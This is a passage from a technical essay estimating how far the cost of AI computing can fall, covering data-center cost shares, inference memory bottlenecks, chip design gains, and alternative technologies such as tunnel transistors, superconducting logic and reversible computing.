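| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other running costs | about 0.3 | 4% |

The figures for the network and buildings are rough, since they follow from the model's rounded totals and yearly charges.

Electricity would be a larger share of the total cost if hardware sold for what it costs to make. A GB200 rack sells for $44,000 to $49,000 per accelerator, while a B200 accelerator costs $6,400 to make, or about 14% of that price. Making the accelerators therefore accounts for only about $0.7 billion of the $5.1 billion a year for servers, barely more than the electricity bill.

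Cutting margins alone would lower the total cost only modestly. If every server cost 75% less, a cut roughly equal to Nvidia's gross margin, AI computing would become only 1.8 times cheaper, because the 40% of the cost in the table that isn't spent on servers would remain.

### How electricity limits the fall in cost

Suppose hardware, buildings and everything else except electricity become *h* times cheaper per operation, and the electricity for each operation becomes *e* times cheaper, through better efficiency or a lower price of power. The total cost then falls by a factor F:

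1/F = 0.93/h + 0.07/e

| Everything except electricity | Electricity unchanged | Electricity 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | 6 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times cheaper | 13 | 61 | 100 | 107 |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 14 | 126 | 613 | 1,000 |
| Free | 14 | 143 | 1,430 | 14,300 |

Electricity makes up about 7% of the cost of computing, so computing would be only about 14 times cheaper if hardware and buildings were free. Even then, a 100,000-fold fall would need electricity per operation to become 7,000 times cheaper (100,000 × 0.07). If hardware and buildings still made up half of the final cost, electricity would have to become 14,000 times cheaper, and hardware and buildings 186,000 times cheaper.

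In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 figures, electricity was 4% of the H100's rental price, so even with free hardware, electricity costs would have to fall 4,000-fold to reach a 100,000-fold gain overall. Either starting point requires more than conventional chips are likely to provide, since the estimated limit for CMOS is 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The GB200 is already about 1.5 times as efficient as the H100. Going from the GB200 to the CMOS limit, with free hardware, would cut the total cost by about 500- to 10,000-fold.

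Electricity would not prevent the 10- to 100-fold reduction in the cost of computing that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders actually expected from hardware. The total cost could fall tenfold without any improvement in energy efficiency if everything else became 31 times cheaper. A 100-fold fall would be possible if the electricity cost fell 14-fold and everything else became 186 times cheaper. The electricity saving would take less than ten years if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace of about a third a year, but the hardware saving would be harder to achieve.

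Energy efficiency lowers more than the electricity bill, because builders size cooling, substations and much of the building by the power the equipment draws. Together with electricity, these make up about 28% of the yearly cost, so a chip that used no energy but cost as much as today's would lower the cost of computing by a factor of only about 1.4.

### Cheaper power, longer-lived chips and slower clocks

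Cheaper power would reduce the required efficiency gain in direct proportion. At two cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8.34, the required gain would fall from 7,000-fold to 1,700-fold. Eliminating the need for any efficiency gain would require a price of about a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, at which a one-gigawatt site would pay around $85,000 a year for power.

Operators could also run their chips only when power is nearly free, such as on sunny afternoons when a grid has surplus solar power. While hardware is expensive, this would raise the cost of computing. A site that ran a quarter of the time would need four times as much equipment to do the same work, and computing would cost 3.7 times as much even if electricity were free. If hardware and buildings were 100 times cheaper, the same plan would roughly halve the cost compared with running continuously. But surplus power is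 limited, and a large AI industry that bought it would push up its price.

Longer-lived chips would lower the cost only modestly. Epoch AI's yearly total falls from $8.5 billion to $7 billion if servers and network equipment last seven years, and rises to $13 billion if they last only three. A seven-year life also raises electricity's share of the total to about 8%, so even free hardware would make computing only 12 times cheaper.

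Improvements in new chips limit how long an old one is worth running. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the full cost per operation of buying, housing and powering a new chip falls 14-fold in about ten years. By then, the electricity alone for an old chip costs as much per operation. Where power and space are scarce, the old chip also uses some that a new one could use, and counting this as a cost brings the break-even point forward to about five years.

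Slower clocks save energy because they allow a lower voltage, but each chip does less work. Suppose a chip at half speed uses half as much energy per operation. To do the same work, the operator needs twice as many servers, which adds 68% to the original cost, and saves half of the 28% of the cost that depends on power. Computing then costs about 1.5 times as much as before. If hardware and buildings were 100 times cheaper, the same change would lower the cost by about a third.

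The estimated limit for CMOS already assumes low voltages, so the 50- to 1,000-fold range includes this saving. Cheaper power would multiply the gain. If hardware were free and power cost two cents a kilowatt-hour, computing would be about 8,000 times cheaper than in Epoch AI's data center with chips at the middle of the CMOS range, and about 40,000 times cheaper with chips at the top.

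## How much can better chip design still add?

A chip uses only part of its energy for arithmetic. It also uses energy to store numbers, move them and control the sequence of steps, and designers can reduce that energy use without better transistors. They have already made the largest reductions. Known design changes would probably allow 1.1 to 6 times as many operations per joule as the chips of 2026 perform.

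### Where the energy goes

In a 2014 talk, the engineer Mark Horowitz presented a table of the energy each operation uses on a 45-nanometer chip. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) uses it to explain the design of Google's TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues updated the table for 7-nanometer chips in 2021. The improvements below come from two summaries of that update, one by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, and the other *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (kevins981, 2021). The last column shows the 45-nanometer figures divided by these improvements.

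| Step | Energy at 45 nm (picojoules) | Improvement by 7 nm | Energy at 7 nm (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two 8-bit numbers | 0.03 | 2.4–4.3× | about 0.01 |
| Multiplying two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 | 2.1–3.2× | 0.3–0.5 |
| Reading 64 bits from a small on-chip memory | 10–20 | 1.3–2.4× | 4–15 |
| Reading 64 bits from DRAM | 1,300–2,600 | 6.3× | 200–400 |

The energy of sending a signal along a given length of wire improved less than twofold. DRAM improved most because of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

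In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), Google engineers Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, uses 40 watts to deliver 1.6 trillion bytes a second, or about 3 picojoules per bit. At that rate, Nvidia's Rubin uses about 470 watts, or 20–26% of its power, to read memory at full speed. Fetching a 4-bit number takes 12 picojoules, as much as Rubin uses for about 200 operations on such numbers.

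Much of the energy goes to equipment outside the chip. In data centers built with Nvidia's GB200, accelerators take 41% of peak power, according to Epoch AI. The rest of the server hardware takes 22%, network switches and similar equipment 9%, and cooling and losses 29%. If the accelerators used no energy, and cooling and losses fell in proportion to the remaining load, the site would still need over 40% of its original power.

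### Why inference waits for data

A language model handles a request in two phases. During the first, prefill, it processes all the request's tokens (words or parts of words) at once. The chip can use each weight (one of the model's internal numbers) on many tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic is usually the limit. During the second, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read every weight in use and does only about two operations with it.

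A model with 100 billion 4-bit weights takes up 50 gigabytes on an Nvidia B200. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the B200 can read 8 trillion bytes and do 9 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second.

1. The chip can read all the weights 160 times a second, so it produces at most 160 tokens a second for one user.
2. Each token takes 200 billion operations, which makes 3.2 × 10^13 a second.
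3. That is about 0.4% of the chip's peak.

Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. On these figures, about 280 users would keep the B200's arithmetic units fully busy. Rubin would need about 460, because its arithmetic speed has grown more than its memory speed since the B200.

Long conversations limit this sharing. A model stores data about the text it has processed so far in a key-value cache, and each user's cache is different. If each cache takes up 5 gigabytes, the B200's 180 gigabytes of memory can hold the weights and only 26 caches. The chip has to read all of that for every token, so its arithmetic units are busy about 3% of the time.

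AI agents make the problem worse, since their context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens over a session. SemiAnalysis calls agentic inference a systems problem, because operators have to move caches between chips, send each conversation to the machine that already holds its cache, and shift older data to cheaper memory.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 because operations per second had become a poor guide to what a chip can do for users. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to produce the one-year growth figures mentioned earlier, 4.6-fold for the capacity to run agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity.

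Most of this growth came from buying more chips. The ratio of the two figures, which is more relevant to design, shows that each unit of rated speed did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. That is a large gain for one year, but it can't continue indefinitely, because once memory and links can keep the arithmetic units busy, further progress depends on improving the arithmetic units themselves.

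Nvidia reports much larger gains. Its Rubin system delivers up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300, according to *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). Nvidia measured this on recorded coding sessions, and SemiAnalysis, which designed the test, had not yet reviewed the result. Rubin's peak 4-bit speed per watt is less than twice the GB300's, so most of a 30-fold gain would have to come from memory, links and software.

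The "up to" 30-fold gain is a best case and is a poor guide to the average. Systems can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. At speeds close to the older system's maximum, that system can serve very few users, so the newer system's relative advantage becomes very large. In the standard industry test MLPerf, a 72-chip Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Since each Rubin chip draws 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power, the gain per watt was probably 1.2- to 1.5-fold, though MLPerf may understate the benefit for long agent sessions.

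### Shorter numbers

Numbers with fewer bits take less energy to move and multiply, and using them has brought one of the largest gains in AI hardware. The last step, from 8 bits to 4, doubles the speed on Rubin.

Little remains to be gained from using fewer bits, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so that the 16 values cover that group's range. The scale factor adds half a bit to each number, making 4.5 bits in total. The same scheme with 2-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits, a 1.8-fold saving, but each number could take only four values. A 2-bit model might need more weights to work equally well, which would cancel some of the saving. Koparkar says that 4-bit weights don't reduce the quality of a model's output, but that isn't evidence that 2-bit weights would do as well.

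### Skipping zeros and larger matrix units

Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can save work by skipping those multiplications. Zeros scattered at random are hard to exploit because finding them takes circuits and energy. Nvidia's chips instead require a regular pattern in which half the weights are zero, which doubles their rated speed.

The actual saving is smaller because the chip has to store the position of each remaining weight. If it keeps two of every four 4-bit weights and adds a 2-bit position to each, it reads 12 bits instead of 16, so memory traffic falls by only a quarter. Developers also have to force half the weights to zero without harming the model. A gain of 1.5-fold beyond ordinary 4-bit arithmetic would be a good result.

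Large matrix units reduce the energy each operation needs for control. On Horowitz's 45-nanometer chip, handling one instruction took 20 to 40 picojoules, about a thousand times the energy of an 8-bit addition. Google's TPUs spread this overhead over a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, which pass numbers directly to their neighbors. Jouppi says the grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and reduces the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. Peake writes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Google's first TPU was 80 times as energy-efficient as an ordinary processor.

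Designers can't repeat that gain because control circuits, which took up 30% of one ordinary processor core, took up only 2% of Google's second TPU. Larger grids would increase reuse a little further, but a grid working on a small batch spends more of its time loading weights. Newer generations still improve. Google Cloud reports that its Ironwood TPU causes 3.7 times less carbon emissions per operation than the TPU v5p, though part of that improvement comes from better transistors.

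### Bringing memory closer

Signals use less energy over shorter distances. An HBM stack already has a layer of logic at the bottom, and chipmakers could put the arithmetic there. Ma and Patterson estimate that this would make memory access two to three times as efficient at the same speed. That would save 10–17% of a Rubin chip's power.

A custom design could stack memory directly on a processor, with many more vertical connections than HBM has. Ma and Patterson expect placing logic near memory to give two to five times the usual data rate per watt. At five times the usual rate, Rubin's 470 watts would deliver nearly 100 trillion bytes a second, and about 90 users would keep its arithmetic units busy instead of 460. Putting processors on the memory chips could give five to ten times the usual rate per watt, but programmers would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that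 rarely interact. Ma and Patterson think this makes such chips too hard to program for large models.

Heat and cost both limit what designers can stack. Advanced packaging and HBM were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper until the shortage of 2026.

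Another approach is to keep the whole model in on-chip memory (SRAM) instead of DRAM. The startup Groq built chips that read their own memory at up to 150 trillion bytes a second, nearly 19 times the B200's rate. But SRAM takes up a lot of space. Even at the density TSMC plans for its A14 process, an 800-square-millimeter chip filled with SRAM would hold under 5 gigabytes, while one HBM4 stack holds 48. Ma and Patterson report that both Groq and Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized chips, later had to add external DRAM. The approach still has a market where speed matters most. Cerebras serves OpenAI's models, and Nvidia hired Groq's team in a $20 billion deal, as Peake reports.

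### Optical links and slower clocks

Electrical signals weaken quickly in copper at high data rates, so sending them more than a few meters takes powerful circuits at both ends. Light in a glass fiber loses almost nothing over such distances. Data centers already use fiber between racks, but the signal first crosses several centimeters of copper to reach the device that converts it to light. Placing the converter beside the chip removes most of that copper.

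Optical links can directly save only a limited amount of power. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the equipment between servers takes about 12% of the power used for computing. Eliminating all of that power use would make the data center only 1.14 times as efficient. Optical links could help more by letting hundreds of chips share one model at full speed, which would keep their arithmetic units busier.

Lower voltage offers a larger saving. Reducing it from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the energy of each switch. Chips run slower at lower voltage, and the extra chips needed to make up the speed normally cost more than the electricity saved, but during decode the arithmetic units are often idle anyway. Ma and Patterson suggest running logic under stacked memory slowly and at low voltage, which would also reduce the heat.

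### Building one model into a chip

The most specialized design fixes a model's weights in the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. It also needs fewer transistors, because a circuit that multiplies by one fixed number is simpler than a multiplier that must handle any number. Multiplying by four, for example, only shifts the binary digits two places, which wiring alone can do.

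The startup Taalas announced such a chip in February 2026. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Taalas reported that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, and uses a tenth of the power. The chip stores the weights at 3 and 6 bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

That speed is about 2.7 × 10^14 operations a second, a quarter of an H100's 16-bit peak. An H100 serving many users could therefore produce as many tokens in total if it were kept reasonably busy. The fixed design's main advantage is speed for each user, and its saving over a busy general-purpose chip is probably well below tenfold.

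Owners of such chips can't install a better model. If a chip becomes obsolete after one year instead of five, it has to cost about a fifth as much to be equally good value. Leaving out HBM saves money, since memory made up nearly half the B200's production cost. But even at one transistor per weight, a trillion-weight model would need as many transistors as three Rubin chips contain. Many large models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so most of those circuits would be idle at any moment. And every user still needs a cache in ordinary, rewritable memory.

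Fixed chips may suit small models that stay in use for years, such as those for speech or translation. They are unlikely to lower the cost of the most capable models while developers replace them every few months.

### Multiplying what is left

A power budget gives a rough estimate of the combined gain. Epoch AI's breakdown, applied to Rubin and excluding cooling, assigns about 13% of the power to memory reads, 45% to the rest of the accelerator, 30% to the rest of the server, and 12% to the network.

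In the low case, memory energy halves, network energy falls by a third, and nothing else changes. Power falls from 100 to about 90, a gain of 1.1-fold. In the high case, memory uses a fifth as much energy, the rest of the accelerator and the server use half as much, and the network uses a quarter as much. Power falls to about 43, a gain of 2.3-fold. These reductions are guesses, guided by the estimates above.

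| Source of gain | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Less energy in circuits, memory, servers and network | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Numbers shorter than 4 bits | 1 | 1.8 |
| Skipping zeros | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Operations per joule** | **1.1** | **6** |
| Busier arithmetic units | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Useful work per joule** | **1.7** | **19** |

Each gain in the table can be made only once. The table omits fixed-weight chips because they save the same memory reads and idle time as stacked memory and busier compute units. It also omits lower voltage because the estimated limit for CMOS already includes it.

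Keeping a chip's arithmetic units busier doesn't count toward the 100,000-fold target, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already assumed that the H100 does 10^15 useful FLOP/s, its full 16-bit peak. Higher utilization would only bring actual performance up to that figure. Rubin at 4 bits already does 11 to 14 times as many operations per joule as an H100 at 16 bits, mostly because it uses shorter numbers. Multiplying that by the remaining design gains gives a total improvement of 12-fold to about 80-fold.

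Multiplying that total by the 200-fold headroom of CMOS would count some gains twice, because both are measured from the H100. The headroom already includes Rubin's better circuits, and halving the energy of the accelerator's logic uses up more of it. Only shorter numbers and skipped zeros reduce the work the circuits must do, and together they could raise Rubin's remaining 4-bit headroom of about 270-fold by another factor of 2.7.

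The savings in memory, servers and networks determine how much of the headroom a data center could use. If Rubin's logic became 270 times as efficient and the other equipment stayed the same, total power would fall only 1.8-fold. Adding the high-case savings everywhere else would bring the reduction to about fivefold. That is somewhat pessimistic, because power converters and fans would shrink along with the chip's demand. But even a 100-fold gain for the whole system would require far larger cuts in the energy used by memory, servers and links than any design described here would achieve.

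## Could a new switch or reversible logic replace the silicon transistor?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw no "real successor" to the silicon transistor among the candidates Sanders had studied, which included reversible computing and negative-capacitance transistors. Except for quantum computers, the candidates below still work with ordinary 0s and 1s but use a different switch or drive the switch differently.

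Most new switches couldn't supply a 100,000-fold gain unless each operation also needed far fewer switches. An H100 uses about 5 × 10^-17 joules each time a transistor switches, including the energy in its wires. A reliable bit at room temperature needs about 2.6 × 10^-19 joules, so a perfect switch that turned only that much energy into heat would use about 190 times less energy. Even a switch at the Landauer limit would use only 17,000 times less. Reversible logic is the exception, because it recovers the energy and avoids erasing bits.

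### Steeper switches

A conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage to change its current tenfold. A switch that needed less could let the whole chip run at a lower voltage. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, going from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut energy use 49-fold. A 100,000-fold cut through voltage alone would mean running at 2.2 millivolts. At room temperature, heat makes the voltage on a typical H100 wire fluctuate by about 6 millivolts, which would drown out the signal.

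Tunnel transistors send electrons through an energy barrier instead of over it, as conventional transistors do. Electrons in a solid can have only certain ranges of energy, called bands. The gate shifts the bands until a filled band on one side of a thin barrier lines up with an empty band on the other, and electrons tunnel across. The filled band has a maximum energy, so it holds almost none of the high-energy electrons that leak over the barrier in a conventional transistor.

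The drawback is a weak on-current, because only some of the electrons that reach the barrier get through, and the share falls exponentially with the barrier's thickness. With less current, the transistor takes longer to charge the next gate. In 2016 researchers at Lund University built a tunnel transistor that needed only 48 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold increase in current. It carried about 10 microamperes per micrometer of width at 0.3 volts, whereas a good silicon transistor carries roughly 1,000 at 0.7 volts.

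An MIT group reported in 2024 that a transistor using nanowires of gallium antimonide and indium arsenide carried 300 microamperes at 0.3 volts. Charging time is proportional to voltage divided by current, so this transistor would take about 1.4 times as long as a silicon one to charge the same wire, but use less than a fifth of the energy. The group made individual devices, not circuits. A chip would need billions of nearly identical nanowires, and the unfamiliar materials would probably make each wafer more expensive.

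Negative-capacitance transistors keep the ordinary barrier but change the gate's insulating layer. The insulator and the channel act as two capacitors in series, so the barrier normally gets only part of the gate voltage:

Millivolts per decade = 60 × (1 + C_channel / C_insulator)

In a ferroelectric material, the internal charges stay shifted even when no voltage is applied. Over a limited range, adding charge to such a material lowers the voltage across it, so its capacitance is negative. If C_insulator is −3 times C_channel, the formula gives 40 millivolts.

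This method doesn't inherently weaken the on-current, because electrons still flow through an ordinary channel. But the two capacitances are hard to match, since the channel's capacitance rises steeply as the transistor turns on. If it becomes larger than the insulator's, the transistor jumps between two states and acts as a memory cell. A design with enough margin to prevent this gains little steepness. In 2018, a Purdue University group reported a transistor that stayed slightly below 60 millivolts per decade without jumping between states.

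Ferroelectric layers may help ordinary transistors more. In 2022 a Berkeley group used a thin layer of hafnium and zirconium oxides to strengthen the gate's control without going below 60 millivolts. Chip factories already use hafnium oxide, so the added cost could be small.

### Nanotubes and atom-thin sheets

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube about a nanometer wide. Electrons move through it easily, and the gate controls such a thin channel well. Nanotube transistors are still subject to the limit of 60 millivolts per decade, but they could carry more current at a lower voltage. Researchers usually estimate a tenfold improvement in energy multiplied by delay, which could mean about a third of the energy and three times the speed.

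The largest well-documented nanotube circuit is a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 transistors, built by an MIT group in 2019. The H100 has nearly six million times as many transistors. In 2024 a Peking University group used 3,000 nanotube transistors to make a small matrix processor that worked on 2-bit numbers.

Purity is a major obstacle. About a third of nanotubes normally grow as metals, which a gate can't turn off. The MIT group calculated that a large chip would ordinarily need tubes that are 99.999999% pure. It designed its circuits to tolerate 99.99% purity, which suppliers could already deliver.

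Atom-thin materials such as molybdenum disulfide are easier to lay down as a continuous film, but making good electrical contact with a sheet three atoms thick is hard. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University reported a 32-bit processor with about 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. It ran at thousands of cycles a second, while silicon processors run at billions.

Neither material, used as an ordinary switch, could come close to a 100,000-fold energy gain. Both would also make chips more expensive at first, because factories would have to add steps and accept lower yields. Their best chance of lowering costs is in stacking, because manufacturers can add these transistors at temperatures low enough to avoid damaging the circuits underneath. Good silicon transistors usually need more heat.

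### Magnetic and spin devices

Magnetic devices store a bit in the direction of a tiny magnet, which keeps its state without power. This eliminates leakage in idle circuits, and manufacturers already sell magnetic memory that works this way. For logic, these devices have been too slow and have needed too much energy to flip. In 2018, Intel researchers proposed a device that would flip the magnet with a voltage instead of a large current. They estimated that it would use 10 to 30 times less energy than a CMOS switch, far short of a 100,000-fold gain.

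The Splitting Infinity essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that spin devices are promising for memory, but that the benefit probably won't justify the new materials and more complicated designs. The extra layers would raise the cost of a chip, though replacing SRAM with dense magnetic memory could offset some of the increase.

### Refrigerated silicon and superconductors

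An ideal refrigerator needs (T_room − T_cold) / T_cold joules of work to remove one joule of heat from a cold chip. For a chip at 4 kelvin (−269°C) in a room at 300 kelvin, that is 74 joules, or 75 including the joule the chip used.

Cooling can't get around the Landauer limit. The limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, but even with an ideal refrigerator, each joule dissipated at 4 kelvin requires 75 joules in total. Any advantage from cooling has to come from devices that work better when cold.

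Silicon works somewhat better at 77 kelvin, where transistors can run at a lower voltage and wires have less resistance. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, is aiming for a 25-fold improvement in performance per watt at this temperature. If that figure excludes the energy used for cooling, an ideal refrigerator would reduce the gain to about sixfold, and a real one would reduce it further. The chips would cost about the same to make as ordinary chips, since they need only modified transistors.

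Superconducting logic offers much more. Superconductors carry current without resistance, and the logic's basic switch is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. A junction can switch in picoseconds with a pulse of around a millivolt. Johnson (2026) gives clock speeds above 100 billion cycles a second for the fastest type of superconducting logic. The most efficient type, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, changes state gradually and uses about 10^-21 joules per bit operation.

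Measurements support that figure. A 2019 experiment cited in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) found an energy of 24 kT per junction in an 8-bit adder, or about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules at 4.2 kelvin.

Johnson puts the energy use of a 4-bit adder at 8 × 10^-15 joules in 5-nanometer CMOS and 8 × 10^-20 joules in superconducting logic. The next table adds refrigeration to the comparison.

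| Refrigerator | Electricity per joule used by the chip | Energy of one superconducting addition | Advantage over CMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 1 J | 8 × 10^-20 J | 100,000-fold |
| Ideal | 75 J | 6 × 10^-18 J | 1,300-fold |
| Large helium plant, roughly | 300 J | 2.4 × 10^-17 J | 330-fold |
| Implied by Johnson | 1,000 J | 8 × 10^-17 J | 100-fold |

The adder itself would have to use just 2.7 × 10^-22 joules to be 100,000 times as efficient when the helium plant's energy is included. That is seven times the minimum energy for erasing one bit at 4 kelvin, and an adder erases several. Superconducting logic could therefore reach the target in practice only if it were also reversible.

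Cooling also reduces the gains from superconducting memory. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to flip. A refrigerator like the one in the table's last row would reduce the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over current chips to about a thousandfold.

Whole systems would gain less than single adders. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) points out that refrigeration, shielding and room-temperature electronics use most of the energy. Superconducting circuits produce signals of a few millivolts, and converting these to the much higher voltages of ordinary chips takes energy, so frequent traffic with ordinary memory would use up much of the saving. Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*,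 modeled machines for training and running language models and found substantial gains in speed, but didn't build one.

Two members of that group, Anna and Quentin Herr, later helped found the startup Snowcap Compute. The company expects its chips to deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, even counting the energy used for cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). eeNews Europe reports that Snowcap planned test chips for the end of 2026.

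The cost of a superconducting chip depends mainly on the size of its components. In one commercial process that DeBenedictis describes, the narrowest superconducting wire in the energy-storage layer is 0.8 micrometers wide, about 15 times the width of the area a transistor occupies in TSMC's N2. The largest demonstrated processors have had tens of thousands of junctions. Faster clocks partly compensate for the larger components, but a chip that replaced an AI accelerator would probably cost more per operation until manufacturers shrank the junctions. The chip also needs a refrigerator, whose cost per operation would be low only in large installations.

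### Quantum computers

Many quantum computers also use superconducting circuits, but they suit different problems. A quantum computer can hold a combination of many possible states and make wrong answers cancel out, which gives very large speedups on problems with the right structure, such as factoring numbers or simulating molecules. A neural network's arithmetic has no such general shortcut. If a model has 100 billion weights, the machine generally has to load all of them, which takes about as many steps as using each weight once, and measuring the result then reveals only a small part of it. Proposed quantum algorithms for matrix problems assume that the data is already in a quantum memory, which nobody has built at a useful scale. Quantum operations are also slow, because error correction needs many physical qubits for each reliable one. A machine running a million reliable operations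 in parallel, each taking a microsecond, would perform 10^12 a second. That is a thousandth of an H100's rate, and each multiplication takes many such operations. Quantum computers therefore won't provide a 100,000-fold gain for ordinary AI, and they would cost far more than the chips they replaced.

### Computing without erasing

Reversible logic avoids the Landauer limit by keeping enough information to run each step backward. A Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. The first two bits don't change, so running the gate again restores the third.

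Keeping every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. In 1973 the IBM researcher Charles Bennett found that a computer could avoid this by running the calculation forward, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backward to clear everything else. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), this takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation, although Bennett later showed how to save much of that time by using slightly more memory.

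Chips use far more than the Landauer energy, so the practical benefit comes from how they charge their wires. An ordinary gate connects a wire with capacitance C directly to the full supply voltage V, and the sudden rush of current turns ½CV² into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time T, so the current stays small. If the path has resistance R, the heat is:

E = (RC/T) × CV²

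When the voltage is raised gradually over a time T, the circuit loses 2RC/T times as much energy as it ordinarily would. If T is 100 times RC, the loss is 2% of the ordinary loss. Lowering the voltage gradually then returns most of the charge to the power supply.

Adiabatic charging needs reversible logic to work well, because the supply can recover charge only through a path that depends on the wire's state. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains that when a circuit erases the information about that state, it loses the full switching energy, roughly a million times the Landauer limit. Sandia National Laboratories argued in 2023 that reversible CMOS would let the energy per switching operation keep falling after ordinary CMOS reaches its minimum.

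### How much energy test chips recover

Measured savings are still small.

| Circuit | Manufacturing process | Clock or data rate | Energy reduction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaire's Ice River, capacitors (2025) | 22 nm | 500 MHz | 1.77-fold | Measured |
| Vaire's Ice River, adder (2025) | 22 nm | 500 MHz | 1.41-fold | Measured |
| University of Edinburgh neural network (2025) | 130 nm | 1 MHz | 2.1- to 6.8-fold | Measured chip, simulated baseline |
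| Eindhoven University gates (2026) | 16 nm | Reduced, for the largest gain | Up to about 5-fold | Simulated |

Ice River comes from Vaire Computing, a London startup. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports a saving of about 30% over a regular chip, which matches the adder's factor of 1.41. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives both factors but describes the baseline as a conventional driver supplying the test structures. If that is right, the saving over a well-designed ordinary adder could be smaller. Cofounder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the chip's logic was simple and unoptimized because Vaire had concentrated on the power supply. Chief executive Rodolfo Rosini told the same outlet that Vaire hides the unusual circuits inside the chip so that it looks like a conventional one to software.

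The Edinburgh chip has 16 artificial neurons and recognizes the direction of arrows in 64-pixel images. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, found that it classified more than 95% of the images correctly. It does part of its calculation with analog voltages, and its clock is about 1,800 times slower than an H100's, so its energy savings are weak evidence of what a fast digital accelerator could save.

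The Eindhoven simulations show why the savings stop growing. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, identified three losses that slower charging doesn't remove:

- The transistor that returns charge turns off before the voltage reaches zero, leaving some charge behind.
- Each gate briefly charges the wrong one of its two outputs, then drains it to ground.
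- In complicated gates, charge gets trapped between transistors.

Reversible gates also move more charge than ordinary ones. Most designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and one wire of each pair charges in every cycle. In an ordinary chip, only about a tenth of the transistors typically switch in a cycle. A reversible version might therefore have to recover about 90% of its energy to match the ordinary chip's energy use, although the disadvantage is smaller in constantly busy arithmetic circuits.

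Leakage sets another limit, because a slower calculation gives the transistors more time to leak. If leakage accounts for 5% of a chip's energy at full speed and the rest falls in proportion to speed, the total is lowest when the chip runs about 4.4 times slower. The saving is then only 2.3-fold. With a hundredth of the leakage, the best saving would be about 22-fold. A 100,000-fold saving would require leakage to be about one part in 40 billion of the chip's energy at full speed.

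The power supply also has to recycle energy efficiently. It usually uses an inductor, a coil that stores energy and returns it each cycle. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programs that made adiabatic test chips and thinks they failed to scale mainly because of energy lost in the inductors. Superconducting inductors would lose very little energy but would have to be kept cold. DeBenedictis calculates that a single layer of them could supply some low-power chips, but an Nvidia B200 would need hundreds of layers.

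### The price of going slowly

Running slowly suits AI because many chips can share its calculations. Halving the clock speed halves the energy of each operation and cuts a chip's power to a quarter. Two chips then do the original work with half the power, as Earley explained to FirstPrinciples. Cooler chips could also sit closer together, shortening the wires between them.

The problem is the cost of the extra chips. In Epoch AI's model data center, servers and network equipment account for 68% of the yearly cost, and electricity, cooling and buildings for about 28%. Suppose reversible chips cost the same as ordinary ones and use the same energy at full speed. If they run *s* times slower, the sum of these two shares becomes 0.68*s* + 0.28/*s*, so any slowdown makes computing more expensive. If hardware were 100 times cheaper, running 6.4 times slower would minimize the total, lowering it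 3.3-fold beyond the savings from cheaper hardware.

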